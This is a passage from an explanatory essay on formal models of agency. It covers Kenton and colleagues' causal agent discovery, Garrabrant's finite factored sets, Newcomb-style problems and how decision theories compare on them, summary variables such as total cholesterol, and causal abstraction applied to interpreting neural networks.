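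If the toy does pass, that may not be a mistake. Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt, and don't require planning or self-awareness, which they associate with a much stronger notion of agency. A large table is also unlikely to be right by accident. With 20 mechanisms that can each take two values, it needs more than a million entries, and whoever filled them in had to work out the effects of each move. MacDermott and colleagues cite a result that a system must have a causal model to adapt, so the toy's table would have to contain one implicitly.

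The toy still adapts only to changes its table covers. If someone swaps its wheels so that "left" moves it right, it will head away from the cheese, whereas a real mouse might learn to compensate. MacDermott and colleagues count the range of changes a system adapts to as one measure of its agency.

### Naming the agent in a factored set

The theory of finite factored sets has no test for whether the rock or the thermostat is an agent. In the speculative final section of the 2021 paper, Garrabrant suggests thinking of a partition as an agent and its parts as the agent's options. The modeller chooses the partition, and the theory doesn't rule out bad choices.

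Garrabrant's definition of observation is useful once someone has identified an agent, but it can't identify one, because even a rock can satisfy it. An agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, is also orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. Suppose one factor is the size of a rock in a pipe, another is whether a valve further up the pipe is open, and only the flow of water matters. The rock's size, treated as its choice, is orthogonal to whether the valve is open, and when the valve is closed, no water flows whatever the rock's size. By this definition, the rock observes that the valve is open.

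A Cartesian frame records which part is the agent, unlike the two-factor set that otherwise matches it. With more factors, a factored set can represent an agent inside a larger one. If the factors are a firm's price, its advertising and its customers' tastes, price can represent the pricing department, and price and advertising together can represent the firm. The modeller still has to specify which factors make up an agent, because the same factored set could equally represent the advertising department and the customers as a team.

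Rohin Shah, summarising the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, described a hope that it could go further. Agency might be one way to "featurize" the world, or choose features to describe it by. Here the features would be an agent and an environment that together determine what happens. The theory compares different choices of variables, so it seems well suited to this. But Shah added that nobody had yet applied it to embedded agency, and there is still no criterion for when a division into agent and environment is a good one.

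MacDermott and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two approaches. In a factored set, a mechanism could be a coarser version of the variable it governs, and an agent's goal a coarser version of its behaviour. A coarser variable never has a larger history than the original, so the goal would come no later than the behaviour in structural time. They mention this only in a footnote and don't derive a test from it.

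### Models, degrees and subagents

Some forum critics doubted that the causal definition describes systems rather than people's models of them. One argued that if nobody can set a mechanism, and can observe it only through the variable it governs, then it exists only in the modeller's imagination. On this view, the mechanisms in the mouse example are beliefs in the mouse's brain, and the arrows should run from the cheese to the belief about cheese. Kenton and colleagues require a procedure for measuring and setting each mechanism, which excludes purely imaginary ones but is hard to meet outside software and laboratories.

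Everitt answered a similar worry elsewhere by comparing a choice of variables to a frame of reference. Once the way to measure and set each variable is fixed, anyone who performs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results. The critic replied with the example of a sprinkler that should water the lawn only when a sensor detects a violet cube. Someone puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but doesn't register as violet on the sensor, and the grass dies. Everitt responded that the person and the sensor were measuring different variables, and conceded that such mismatches could matter for a superintelligence, but pointed out that they affect ordinary language just as much.

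Another complaint was that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues agree that agency comes in degrees and list eight dimensions of it, including how many options a system has, how much influence its actions have, and how quickly and effectively it adapts. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but there is no single scale. AlphaGo, for example, pursues its goal more coherently than a human but has far fewer options.

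MacDermott and colleagues suggest using regret to measure how effectively a system adapts. Regret is the difference between the best achievable result and the system's own. In the four kinds of enclosure with p and q high or low, an optimal mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that picks the better side only 70% of the time gets it in 58% of runs, so its regret is 0.12. A mouse that always goes right matches the optimal mouse in two kinds of enclosure, but gets the cheese only 30% of the time in the other two, where its regret is 0.4. Its worst-case regret is twice that of a mouse that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues have not combined their dimensions into one measure, and list this as future work.

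The same critic asked how the definition could accommodate subagents, such as the departments of a firm. If two departments both maximise the firm's profit, terminal edges connect both decision rules to the same utility, and the algorithm identifies a single agent. Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in a game where a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from the person's actions. The robot and the person share a utility, so the algorithm wrongly merges them. As a possible solution, Kenton and colleagues suggest also checking whether the arrows among an agent's decision rules form a cycle, but they leave this to future work.

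## Newcomb's problem: an agent that its environment predicts

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known case of an embedded agent whose world contains a prediction of its own choice. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), a player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. Its past predictions were right 99% of the time.

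By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the box or not, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one. But players who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and players who take both leave with $11,000 (the sure $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million). What the predictor puts in the box depends on the player's choice, even though the predictor fills the box first.

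### A model that comes before the choice

Garrabrant developed finite factored sets largely to get rid of such loops. In *Saving Time* (2021), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes agency as "time travel". An agent predicts what its actions would lead to and acts on that prediction, so in a sense the consequence causes the action that precedes it.

Filan described the loop to him using the game of Go. A player thinks about what a move would lead to, plays it, and gets the expected outcome. If the expectation is a function of the outcome, arrows run from the outcome to the expectation, from the expectation to the move, and from the move back to the outcome.

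Garrabrant proposes separating the consequences of a choice from a coarse model of them. The model comes before the choice, and the consequences come after it. In Newcomb's problem, a coarse model of the player's action likewise comes before the predictor fills the box, and the action itself comes later.

*Saving Time* also considers the simpler answer that there are several kinds of "before". In a simulation of every atom, the box is filled before the player decides. But the player, who is made of those atoms, shouldn't decide as though nothing depended on the decision. Garrabrant thinks this answer is right but doesn't go far enough, because of cases like the FairBots. These are two programs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each FairBot reads the other's code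 and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. A theorem in logic implies that they do cooperate, and each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's. Here Garrabrant wants to say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program actually runs.

Pearl's graphs represent this badly. A coarse model is a function of the detailed consequences, so the natural arrow runs from the consequences to the model, which is the wrong direction. Even if a modeller reverses the arrow, they can add a second copy of the coarse variable that is computed from the consequences. The two copies always agree, and nothing in the graph prevents swapping them. This ambiguity can't occur in a factored set, because two variables that divide the outcomes in the same way are the same variable.

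The mouse on ice can illustrate the proposed order with three factors: the side where the cheese usually is, whether the mouse walks or runs, and whether it slips. The mouse expects to land on the cheese side unless it slips. Its move consists of a direction and a pace, and the consequences are where it lands, at what pace, and whether it slipped. The expectation has only the cheese side in its history, the move has the cheese side and the pace, and the consequences have all three factors. The expectation is also a coarse version of the consequences, since the landing side and whether the mouse slipped together determine which way it was heading.

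Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, in which case a model is not a function of reality. Garrabrant agreed, but said that it often is one in a high-level description. Two calculators are not perfectly linked as physical objects, but anyone who describes them only as calculators can treat them as if they were. In the mouse example, the order comes from the way each variable feeds into the next, so it doesn't depend on the expectation being right. If a misleading smell sometimes sends the mouse to the wrong side, the smell is a fourth factor, and it enters the histories of the expectation, the move and the consequences. Abstraction only explains why the expectation and the consequences were easy to confuse.

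### Which comes first, the choice or the prediction?

Garrabrant told Filan that if the predictor is never wrong, Newcomb's problem needs only one variable, "what you do", which is an input to both how the box is filled and what you choose. The problem seems to contain a loop only because this variable comes logically before the filling of the box, even though you physically make the choice afterwards.

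Modelling a predictor that is right 99% of the time takes more factors. Suppose there are three, each with two values: the player's inclination to take one box or both, whether the player departs from it at the last moment, and whether the predictor misreads it. The history of the choice is then the inclination and the departure, while the history of the prediction is the inclination and the misreading. Neither history contains the other, so neither the choice nor the prediction comes first in structural time.

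Garrabrant also defines conditional time, the order of two variables given some event. Given that the player follows the inclination, the history of the choice is the inclination alone, and the choice comes strictly before the prediction. Given instead that the predictor doesn't misread, the prediction comes strictly before the choice. Given both, the choice and the prediction are the same variable.

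Frequencies can distinguish these cases. Suppose that 70% of players take one box, and that the predictor is right for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Whether the predictor is right is then independent of the choice but not of the prediction, because 99.6% of its one-box predictions are right but only 97.7% of its two-box predictions are. These are the conditions of the telegraph example, with the choice as the bit sent and the prediction as the bit received. An observer without a clock would conclude that players choose first and that the predictor then reports their choices with occasional errors. This order, inferred from data, is the "logical" order that *Saving Time* asks for.

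However, the order depends on who makes the mistakes, and no agent is needed to produce it. Two thermometers that report whether a freezer is below zero have the same eight outcomes. Given that one of them never errs, its reading comes before the other's. Garrabrant mentioned to Filan a "vague hope" that agents might be systems in which different notions of time disagree. The thermometers are a problem for this idea because they would count as agents. Garrabrant also said he was more confused about how to define an agent than before he had factored sets, because "time travel" makes less sense as a definition once time no longer has loops.

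Garrabrant thinks real loops arise when the player can partly simulate the predictor. The player might then see a prediction of the current choice and do the opposite. He answers that this prediction sits inside the player's own computation, so it can't reproduce every step of that computation. It must be a coarser fact about the computation, and can therefore come earlier. He has not worked this out as a factored set.

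### Seeing a fact without observing it

The definition of observation that the rock in the pipe met is more precise. It requires the choice to be orthogonal to whether an event happens and, given that the event doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant explains that an agent that observes an event in this sense can safely assume it happens. The choice can't affect whether the event happens, and makes no difference if it doesn't.

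A person with an umbrella can meet both conditions. Let the factors be whether it rains, whether the person would carry the umbrella in rain, and whether they would carry it in dry weather. There are eight outcomes, and the person cares about the weather and about whether they are carrying an umbrella. Treat the rainy-day decision as the agent:

1. Its history is its own factor, which is separate from the weather, so it is orthogonal to whether it rains.
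2. Given that it is dry, everything the person cares about depends only on the dry-day decision, so the rainy-day decision is orthogonal to that too.

The rainy-day decision therefore observes that it is raining, and the dry-day decision likewise observes that it is dry. Under Garrabrant's extended definition, the person's whole policy observes the weather, because it splits into parts that each observe one kind of weather. Someone who has to decide the evening before has only one umbrella factor. Their decision is still orthogonal to the weather, but it determines whether they carry an umbrella on a dry day. The second condition fails, so they don't observe the rain.

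In transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant takes from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, the player can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing the million there. The factors are the player's response to seeing the second box full, the player's response to seeing it empty, and whether the predictor errs. The second box is full if the player would take only that box on seeing it full and the predictor doesn't err, or if the player would take both and the predictor errs.

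If the agent is the response to a full box and only money matters, the first condition fails, because whether the box is full depends on that response. The second holds, because when the box is empty the winnings depend only on the response to an empty box. By this definition, a player who sees the million doesn't observe it. The player can't safely treat the million as fixed, because its presence depends on how the player would respond to it. Players who would take both boxes find the second one full only 1% of the time, and average $11,000. Players who take only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, average $990,010.

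The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on tails. The two factors, the coin and whether the player pays on tails, are orthogonal, so the first condition holds. But given heads, the winnings depend entirely on what the player would have done on tails. So when the coin lands tails, the player sees the result but does not observe it in the formal sense, because the player's decision also affects the winnings on heads.

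Garrabrant suggests orthogonality could also be an assumption that agents make to simplify their decisions. Someone who sees a coin land heads might assume that nothing they do now matters in the worlds where it landed tails. This assumption is usually harmless, but in counterfactual mugging, a player who makes it and keeps the $100 gives up $4,950 on average.

The definition identifies what is unusual in each problem, but not which action the player should take. It also requires someone to decide in advance that the player's responses are factors and that the predictor reads the same factor that the player later acts on.

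### A decision rule that the predictor reads

Kenton and colleagues have in mind the arrows that lead back to the mouse's decision rule when they compare their definition with the one in *Saving Time*, which they also trace to a 1951 cybernetics conference volume. The cheese rule roughly corresponds to Garrabrant's coarse model, because it describes in general terms what the move will lead to and influences the move beforehand. But in Garrabrant's account the model belongs to the agent. The mechanised graph has no variable for the mouse's beliefs, only an assumption that the mouse learns of any change. If someone misled the mouse about the cheese, it would act on its model rather than the real cheese rule.

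In Newcomb's problem, an arrow also leads out of the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither the choice nor the prediction causes the other, since forcing either to change leaves the other as it was. A causal graph therefore needs a common cause, the player's predisposition. In their mechanised graph, this common cause is the decision rule. One arrow leads from it to the choice, and another to the mechanism that governs the prediction. The choice and the prediction both affect the payoff, and the graph has no cycle.

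This graph also includes the causal path that intervening on actions did not reveal in the job interview example, because changing the applicant's decision rule changes the interviewer's prediction.

### Six ways to calculate the same choice

Whether the player should take one box depends on how to calculate the expected payoff of a choice. MacDermott and colleagues use their graph to separate three main answers:

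- Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence and calculates E(payoff | choice, observations).
- Causal decision theory treats the choice as an intervention and calculates E(payoff | do(choice), observations).
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule instead and calculates E(payoff | do(decision rule)).

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential calculation favours taking one box, with an expected value of $990,000, over taking both, with an expected value of $11,000. The causal calculation cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the choice, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, however likely the million is. The functional calculation keeps that arrow and changes the rule, which affects both the choice and the prediction, so it favours taking one box.

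When the boxes are transparent, the evidential player can see the million, so the choice gives no further evidence about it, and the player takes both boxes. (One sentence in the paper has causal decision theory taking one box here, but the paper's table and argument have it taking two.) Functional decision theory still takes one box because its formula doesn't include what the player sees. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature "updatelessness". It requires both choosing a rule and not conditioning on observations, since a player who takes the million into account before choosing a rule will still choose to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues also note that evidential and causal players would gladly make a binding commitment in advance to take one box, because it would raise their average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

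The evidential and causal players condition on the contents of the box as if they had observed them in Garrabrant's sense. They lose money because his first condition for observation does not hold.

A third problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, separates functional from causal decision theory. The opponent runs on the same source code as the player. Intervening on the player's decision rule could mean changing how only the player's copy of the code compiles, which leaves the twin's rule unchanged, or changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, which changes the twin's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second a logical intervention. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same distinction. Its causal agent intervenes on a physical fact about how her body behaves, while its functional agent intervenes on a logical fact about how her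 decision function behaves.

Combining the three kinds of calculation with the choice of whether to condition on observations gives six theories:

| Decision theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
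| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The theories also differ in what a player would have to find out to apply them. A player can make the evidential calculation by watching similar players and recording what they see, choose and win. The causal calculation requires an experiment that assigns choices at random in a way the predictor can't foresee, and its updateless version requires one that assigns decision rules. Nobody knows what experiment would suffice for functional decision theory, even in principle, because nobody can change what a piece of code computes everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues say that applying this theory would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. They consider updateless evidential decision theory an adequate substitute, since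 it needs only frequencies and seems to disagree with the functional theory only on problems that may not be well defined.

The gap also affects the discovery of agents, because Kenton and colleagues require a procedure for setting every mechanism, and no such procedure exists for a logical decision rule. Garrabrant hopes to infer logical causes from an algorithm's probabilities, but the problem of fair coins still applies.

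### Predictions that can't come true

Some versions of transparent Newcomb do contain a loop. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects the player to take only that box, whatever the player sees, then the choice affects the prediction and the prediction affects the choice. A player who takes both boxes when that box is full, and only that box when it is empty, makes every prediction wrong, so no predictor can be reliable about this player. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring predictions to depend on the decision rule and never on the decision itself. Predicting the response to a full box, as in the version above, is one way to do this.

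A factored set fails at the same point. A factorization needs exactly one outcome for each combination of factor values. Suppose one factor is the player's rule for responding to what is in the box, and the other is whether the predictor errs. When the predictor doesn't err, the contrary rule allows no outcome. The rule of taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty allows two, because the prediction is right whether the box is full or empty. If the predictor instead predicts the response to a full box, every combination has exactly one outcome.

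In a mechanised graph, the two FairBots' decision rules would form a cycle, violating Kenton and colleagues' assumption that the equations have exactly one solution. If the graph records only that each program cooperates when the other does, the equations have two solutions, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. The proof that the FairBots cooperate comes from logic, which the graph leaves out. If we replace one FairBot with a program that always does the opposite of its opponent, the equations have no solution.

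### A farmer and a cat

Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which their algorithm misses an agent because that agent benefits only from how another agent reacts to its policy. They illustrate the case with a diagram of a red agent and a blue agent, which would also fit a farmer and a cat.

The farmer wants the cat to visit the barn and keep the mice away. The cat likes milk and dislikes wasted trips, but it can't tell from outside whether there is any milk. On a given day, the milk affects only the cat's payoff, while the cat's visit affects both payoffs. No chain of object-level arrows leads from the milk to the farmer's payoff. But if the farmer puts out milk every day, the cat learns to come. The influence runs from the farmer's rule to the cat's rule, then to the visit and the farmer's payoff.

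To test whether the farmer's rule responds to the farmer's payoff, Algorithm 1 holds all other mechanisms fixed, including the cat's rule. If the cat will come or stay away regardless of the milk, the farmer has no reason to prefer one milk rule to another. Under the assumption about ties, the farmer keeps the same rule whether the payoff rewards visits or punishes them. The algorithm therefore finds no arrow and labels the milk and the farmer's payoff as chance nodes and the cat as the only agent. An experimenter who let the cat adapt would get a different result, because a farmer who no longer wanted the cat around would stop putting out milk.

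Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is accurate here and the mistake occurs in the second algorithm, which identifies agents from the graph. They say their assumptions rule out agents that exploit this route, and they leave open which agents learn to do so.

Newcomb's problem becomes the same case if the transparent box is always empty. When the box holds $1,000, the algorithm identifies the player as an agent, because the player would leave the box if taking it cost $1,000 instead, even with the prediction rule held fixed. When the box is always empty, the choice affects the winnings only through the prediction. The algorithm would then label the choice a chance node, even though a million dollars could depend on it.

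Even when the algorithm finds the player, it can't represent one who takes a single box because the predictor reads the player's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to the other mechanisms as they stand, and taking both boxes is the best response to any fixed prediction rule. Suppose this player would take both boxes if an experimenter filled the box at random 99% of the time. The prediction rule is to fill the box with probability 0.99 in both situations, but the player's decision rule is different, so no equation can compute it from the values of the other mechanisms. The modeller would have to add a variable for whether the predictor is reading the player. The farmer example has the same problem, since the milk rule depends on whether the cat is free to react as well as on what the cat does.

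This problem comes from assuming equilibrium play, in which each agent takes the others' rules as given. Another problem comes from the choice of nodes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton's algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the modeller draws the mechanism variables but not if they are left out, although the causal model is essentially the same. MacDermott and colleagues' two causal graphs of Newcomb's problem illustrate this. The player's predisposition is an ordinary variable in one graph and a decision rule in the other. The graphs explain the link between choice and prediction equally well, but only the second has the form that the algorithm needs.

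Drawing the decision rule as a node also separates the agent from its world, which may not be possible for an embedded agent. The graph can show a predictor that contains a model of the player with a single arrow from the decision rule, but it has no obvious way to show a player who simulates part of the predictor and finds a prediction of the current choice there. A factored set can include that prediction as a coarse variable alongside the detailed computation that contains it, but someone would still have to specify the factors.

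## Temperature and cholesterol: variables that summarise other variables

A player's prediction of their own choice summarises a more detailed process. Temperature is a more familiar example. It summarises the energies of particles, and many combinations of energies give the same temperature. An agent that is smaller than its world can't keep track of every particle, so it has to reason with summaries like these. They are hard to handle with causal graphs, even in very small examples.

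### A meter that reads the sum

Take two bits and their sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. A meter displays the sum, but an independent fault sometimes makes it read one too high. (This is a finite version of an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, who take the mean of several numbers and add noise to it.) Let B be the pair of bits, Y the sum and Z the reading. As long as neither the bits nor the fault are certain in advance, three facts hold:

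- B and Z are independent given Y. If the sum is 1, the meter reads 1 or 2 depending only on the fault, so it makes no difference which bit is the 1.
- Y and Z are independent given B. The bits fix the sum, and a variable with only one possible value is independent of everything.
- Z is not independent of B and Y together. The meter can read 0 when the sum is 0, but not when the sum is 2.

No causal graph can show all three facts, because d-separation obeys the intersection axiom, which says that if a graph separates Z from B given Y, and Z from Y given B, then it separates Z from B and Y together. If a graph broke this rule, it would have a path from Z to B or Y that is open when nothing is known. No arrows meet head to head on such a path, so only learning a variable on it can close it. If the path reaches B first, the part from Z to B doesn't contain Y, so it stays open when Y is known,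 and the graph doesn't separate Z from B given Y. If the path reaches Y first, the part from Z to Y stays open when B is known, and the graph doesn't separate Z from Y given B. Adding hidden variables doesn't help, because the argument applies to any path.

The natural graph is B → Y → Z. It shows the first and third facts but not the second, because knowing B does not block the arrow from Y to Z. This omission can cause errors in programs that infer graphs from data. Many of these programs start by connecting every pair of variables, then remove a connection if the pair is independent given other variables. Here they would remove the connection between B and Z because of the first fact, and the one between Y and Z because of the second. The meter would then have no connections, even though it depends on the bits.

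A 1990 extension, D-separation with a capital D, lets the modeller mark a node as a function of its direct causes. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it doesn't cover their example either. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) describes a more general limitation, which is that the mark doesn't specify which function the node is. Suppose Equal records whether the two bits are equal, and a noisy sensor reads the first bit. Anyone who knows Equal and the second bit can work out the first bit, so the sensor adds no information about it. Now replace Equal with a variable that records whether both bits are 1. If the second bit is 0, this variable is 0 whatever the first bit is, so the sensor becomes useful again. The graph is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the graph can distinguish them.

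### Three factors

A factored set handles the meter without any special marks. The factors are the first bit, the second bit and the fault, which give eight outcomes. The histories, meaning the factors that each variable depends on, are as follows:

| What is known | History of the bits B | History of the sum Y | History of the reading Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both bits | both bits | both bits and the fault |
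| the sum is 0 or 2 | none | none | the fault |
| the sum is 1 | both bits | none | the fault |
| both bits | none | none | the fault |

If the sum is 0 or 2, the bits are certain and have no history. If it is 1, the bits must differ, so their history contains both of their factors. In either case, the reading depends only on the fault. Once the sum is known, then, B and Z share no factor, so they are orthogonal given Y. Once both bits are known, the sum has no history and is orthogonal to Z. When nothing is known, B and Z share two factors, so they are not orthogonal. The factored set therefore represents all three facts correctly.

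Garrabrant and colleagues compare the three relations by six rules. In the table, "independent" stands for whichever relation the column is about:

| Rule | If | then | Statistical independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A is independent of B | B is independent of A | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | A is independent of B and C together | A is independent of B | yes | yes | yes |
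| Weak union | A is independent of B and C together | A is independent of C given B | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | A is independent of B, and of C given B | A is independent of B and C together | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | A is independent of B given C, and of C given B | A is independent of B and C together | no | yes | no |
| Composition | A is independent of B, and of C | A is independent of B and C together | no | yes | yes |

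Garrabrant and colleagues point out that orthogonality differs from statistical independence on one rule and from d-separation on two. The kind of difference matters more than the number. Composition fails for probabilities only because of coincidences, such as a fair coin or a perfectly random encryption key, which a theory of structure can reasonably leave out. Intersection holds for probabilities when every combination of values is possible, but a summary always makes some combinations impossible, such as two 0s with a sum of 2. In the meter example, intersection fails whatever the bits' biases, so a theory that requires it gets the structure wrong.

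A model is a perfect map of a distribution if the independences it shows are exactly the ones that hold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever some causal graph is a perfect map, the factored space built from that graph is one too. The converse is false. Their smallest counterexample has a single factor with the values 0, 1 and 2, and a summary that records whether the value is above 0. Given the value, the summary is fixed and therefore independent even of itself, which no graph can show. Factored spaces are thus strictly more expressive than graphs, but some distributions have no perfect map among factored spaces either. For example, no factored space is a perfect map of two fair coins and Equal, because they violate composition.

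### What a sum reveals about order

Summary variables can also provide evidence about causes. Suppose a garden gets between 0 and 10 litres of rain each week. The gardener chooses a weekly total of between 20 and 30 litres of water, without regard to the weather, and uses a hose to supply whatever the rain doesn't. The total is then independent of the rain, although the amount of hose water depends on it.

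Mayer proves that if one variable is independent of its sum with another, and the independence is not a coincidence of the probabilities, then the first variable is a direct or indirect cause of the second. The proof assumes that both variables vary and that each variable in the causal model has some noise of its own. It follows the telegraph argument, with the total in place of Equal, and shows that the history of the hose water contains the rain's whole history. The same proof works for any operation that can be undone as addition can. The telegraph is a special case, since two bits are equal exactly when their sum is even.

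So the rain comes first, but this doesn't show that the gardener is an agent, because a float valve that tops up a tank would produce the same data. Mayer calls the setting a toy one and hopes the theory will lead to better methods of causal discovery. Functions of variables had been used in this way before. Garrabrant and colleagues cite 2017 work by Lee and Spekkens that infers causes from such independences but covers only two binary variables.

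Litres of rain and energies of particles vary continuously, so finite sets can only approximate them. Mayer extends the theory to any number of factors, including infinitely many, with any range of values. This is difficult because distributions may differ in which events have probability zero. In the finite theory, a single distribution that makes every outcome possible can serve as the reference for all the others. If the factors have a continuous range of values, no distribution can do this, even with only two factors. Mayer therefore fixes one reference distribution and considers only distributions that give probability zero to the same events. With that restriction, histories exist and the fundamental theorem holds, but histories depend on the reference. In one of Mayer's examples, the same variable has a history of one factor under one reference distribution and two factors under another.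 The theory still doesn't cover processes in continuous time, which Garrabrant especially wanted to include. If the state at every moment depends on the state just before, nobody can change one of these dependences while keeping the rest fixed.

### Setting a summary

Setting the sum of two bits to 1 requires setting the bits, and there are two ways to do that. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history, so that there is only one way to set it. The pair of bits is counterfactable, but the sum is not, because a sum of 1 does not determine which bit is 1.

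The relative version of the condition is weaker. A variable is counterfactable relative to W if, given the variable's value, the factors in its history are jointly orthogonal to W. The sum is counterfactable relative to the meter reading, because the bits are orthogonal to the reading once the sum is known. Suppose both bits are 0 and the fault is present, so the meter reads 1. If someone raises the sum to 1, the meter will read 2 whichever bit they change. But the sum is not counterfactable relative to the first bit, which could be either 0 or 1 if the sum were raised to 1.

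Total cholesterol is a summary with more serious consequences. In the usual simplified account, it combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In a small model with invented numbers, LDL and HDL are each low (0) or high (1), and total cholesterol is their sum. Susceptibility is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A person gets heart disease if susceptibility plus LDL minus HDL is at least 2.

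| LDL | HDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 20% |
| low | high | 1 | 10% |
| high | low | 1 | 40% |
| high | high | 2 | 20% |

The factors are LDL, HDL and susceptibility. When the total is 1, heart disease still depends on which component is high, so the history of heart disease given that total includes LDL and HDL. The total is therefore not counterfactable relative to heart disease. Raising the total from 0 to 1 may double a person's risk or halve it, depending on which component rises. Two diets could raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease in trials, and both results would be correct.

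Observing people instead of experimenting on them doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on how many of the people with a total of 1 have high LDL. If two thirds do, 30% of the whole group gets heart disease, and a total of 1 looks dangerous. If only one third do, the figure is 20%, the same as for a total of 0, and the extra cholesterol looks harmless.

Total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total, so whether a summary is adequate depends on its purpose. Garrabrant suggests a general criterion for abstraction based on this. A simple variable summarises a complicated one well if, given the simple one, the complicated one is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. He describes the idea as vague and rough, but it gives the right answers for the meter and for cholesterol.

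Counterfactability suits summaries better than other variables. The only way to set a sum is to change its terms, but someone can hold a meter's needle in place without touching the bits. Like pushing the mouse into a square, this intervention is easy to represent in a causal graph but not in the factored set. A reading of 1 could come from a sum of 1 without the fault or a sum of 0 with it, so the reading is not counterfactable relative to the sum.

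### Two models and a map

The main alternative, causal abstraction, keeps a separate causal model for each level of detail and asks whether the models agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop a version that builds on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern from 2019, though they trace the idea back at least to Simon and Ando in 1961. One map translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, and another map translates interventions. The models agree if two procedures always give the same result:

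1. Intervene in the detailed model, let it run, and translate the resulting state.
2. Translate the intervention, carry it out in the simpler model, and let that model run.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the simpler model also stands for its own group of detailed variables, and no two groups overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that a modeller can build any such translation by dropping some variables, merging groups of others into single variables, and then merging values that need not be distinguished.

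For the meter, the modeller merges the two bits into one variable with the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, and then merges 01 with 10 to get the sum. Setting the bits to 01 or to 10 gives a reading of 1 plus the fault, and the simpler model gives the same reading for a sum of 1. For cholesterol, merging 01 with 10 fails. In a person with a susceptibility of 1, high LDL alone causes heart disease and high HDL alone doesn't, but both translate to a total of 1. The simpler model gives only one outcome for that total, so it must differ from the detailed model in one of the two cases. Causal abstraction and relative counterfactability therefore give the same result on both examples.

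Merging values can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Whether the target is red is a better variable because it separates the targets the bird pecks at from those it doesn't.

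### Swapping values inside a network

Geiger and colleagues want causal abstraction to serve as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find understandable algorithms inside trained neural networks. Networks are ideal for this in one respect, because a researcher can read and overwrite any number inside them exactly, whereas nobody can set every particle in the weather or every cell in a brain.

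The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. They then make the corresponding replacement in the proposed algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. The proportion of replacements for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

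Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network with hand-set weights that receives two pairs of shapes. It should answer "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues assign four neurons in the first hidden layer to each check and ignore the second hidden layer. Suppose the input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, so the correct answer is "false". If a researcher overwrites the four neurons for the second pair with their values from a run in which that pair was two triangles, the corresponding change in the algorithm makes its answer "true". The network's answer should change too, and Geiger and colleagues built the network so that it does.

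The experiment can also detect an algorithm that gives the right answers but doesn't match how the network computes them. Another of their networks outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three internal values are how far the first number exceeds the second (or 0 if it doesn't), how far the second exceeds the first (or 0), and the sum of the two numbers. The output is half the total of these values. For the inputs 3 and 1, the internal values are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. Geiger and colleagues drop the sum and merge the other two values into one that records only whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The algorithm then outputs the first number if it is, and the second otherwise.

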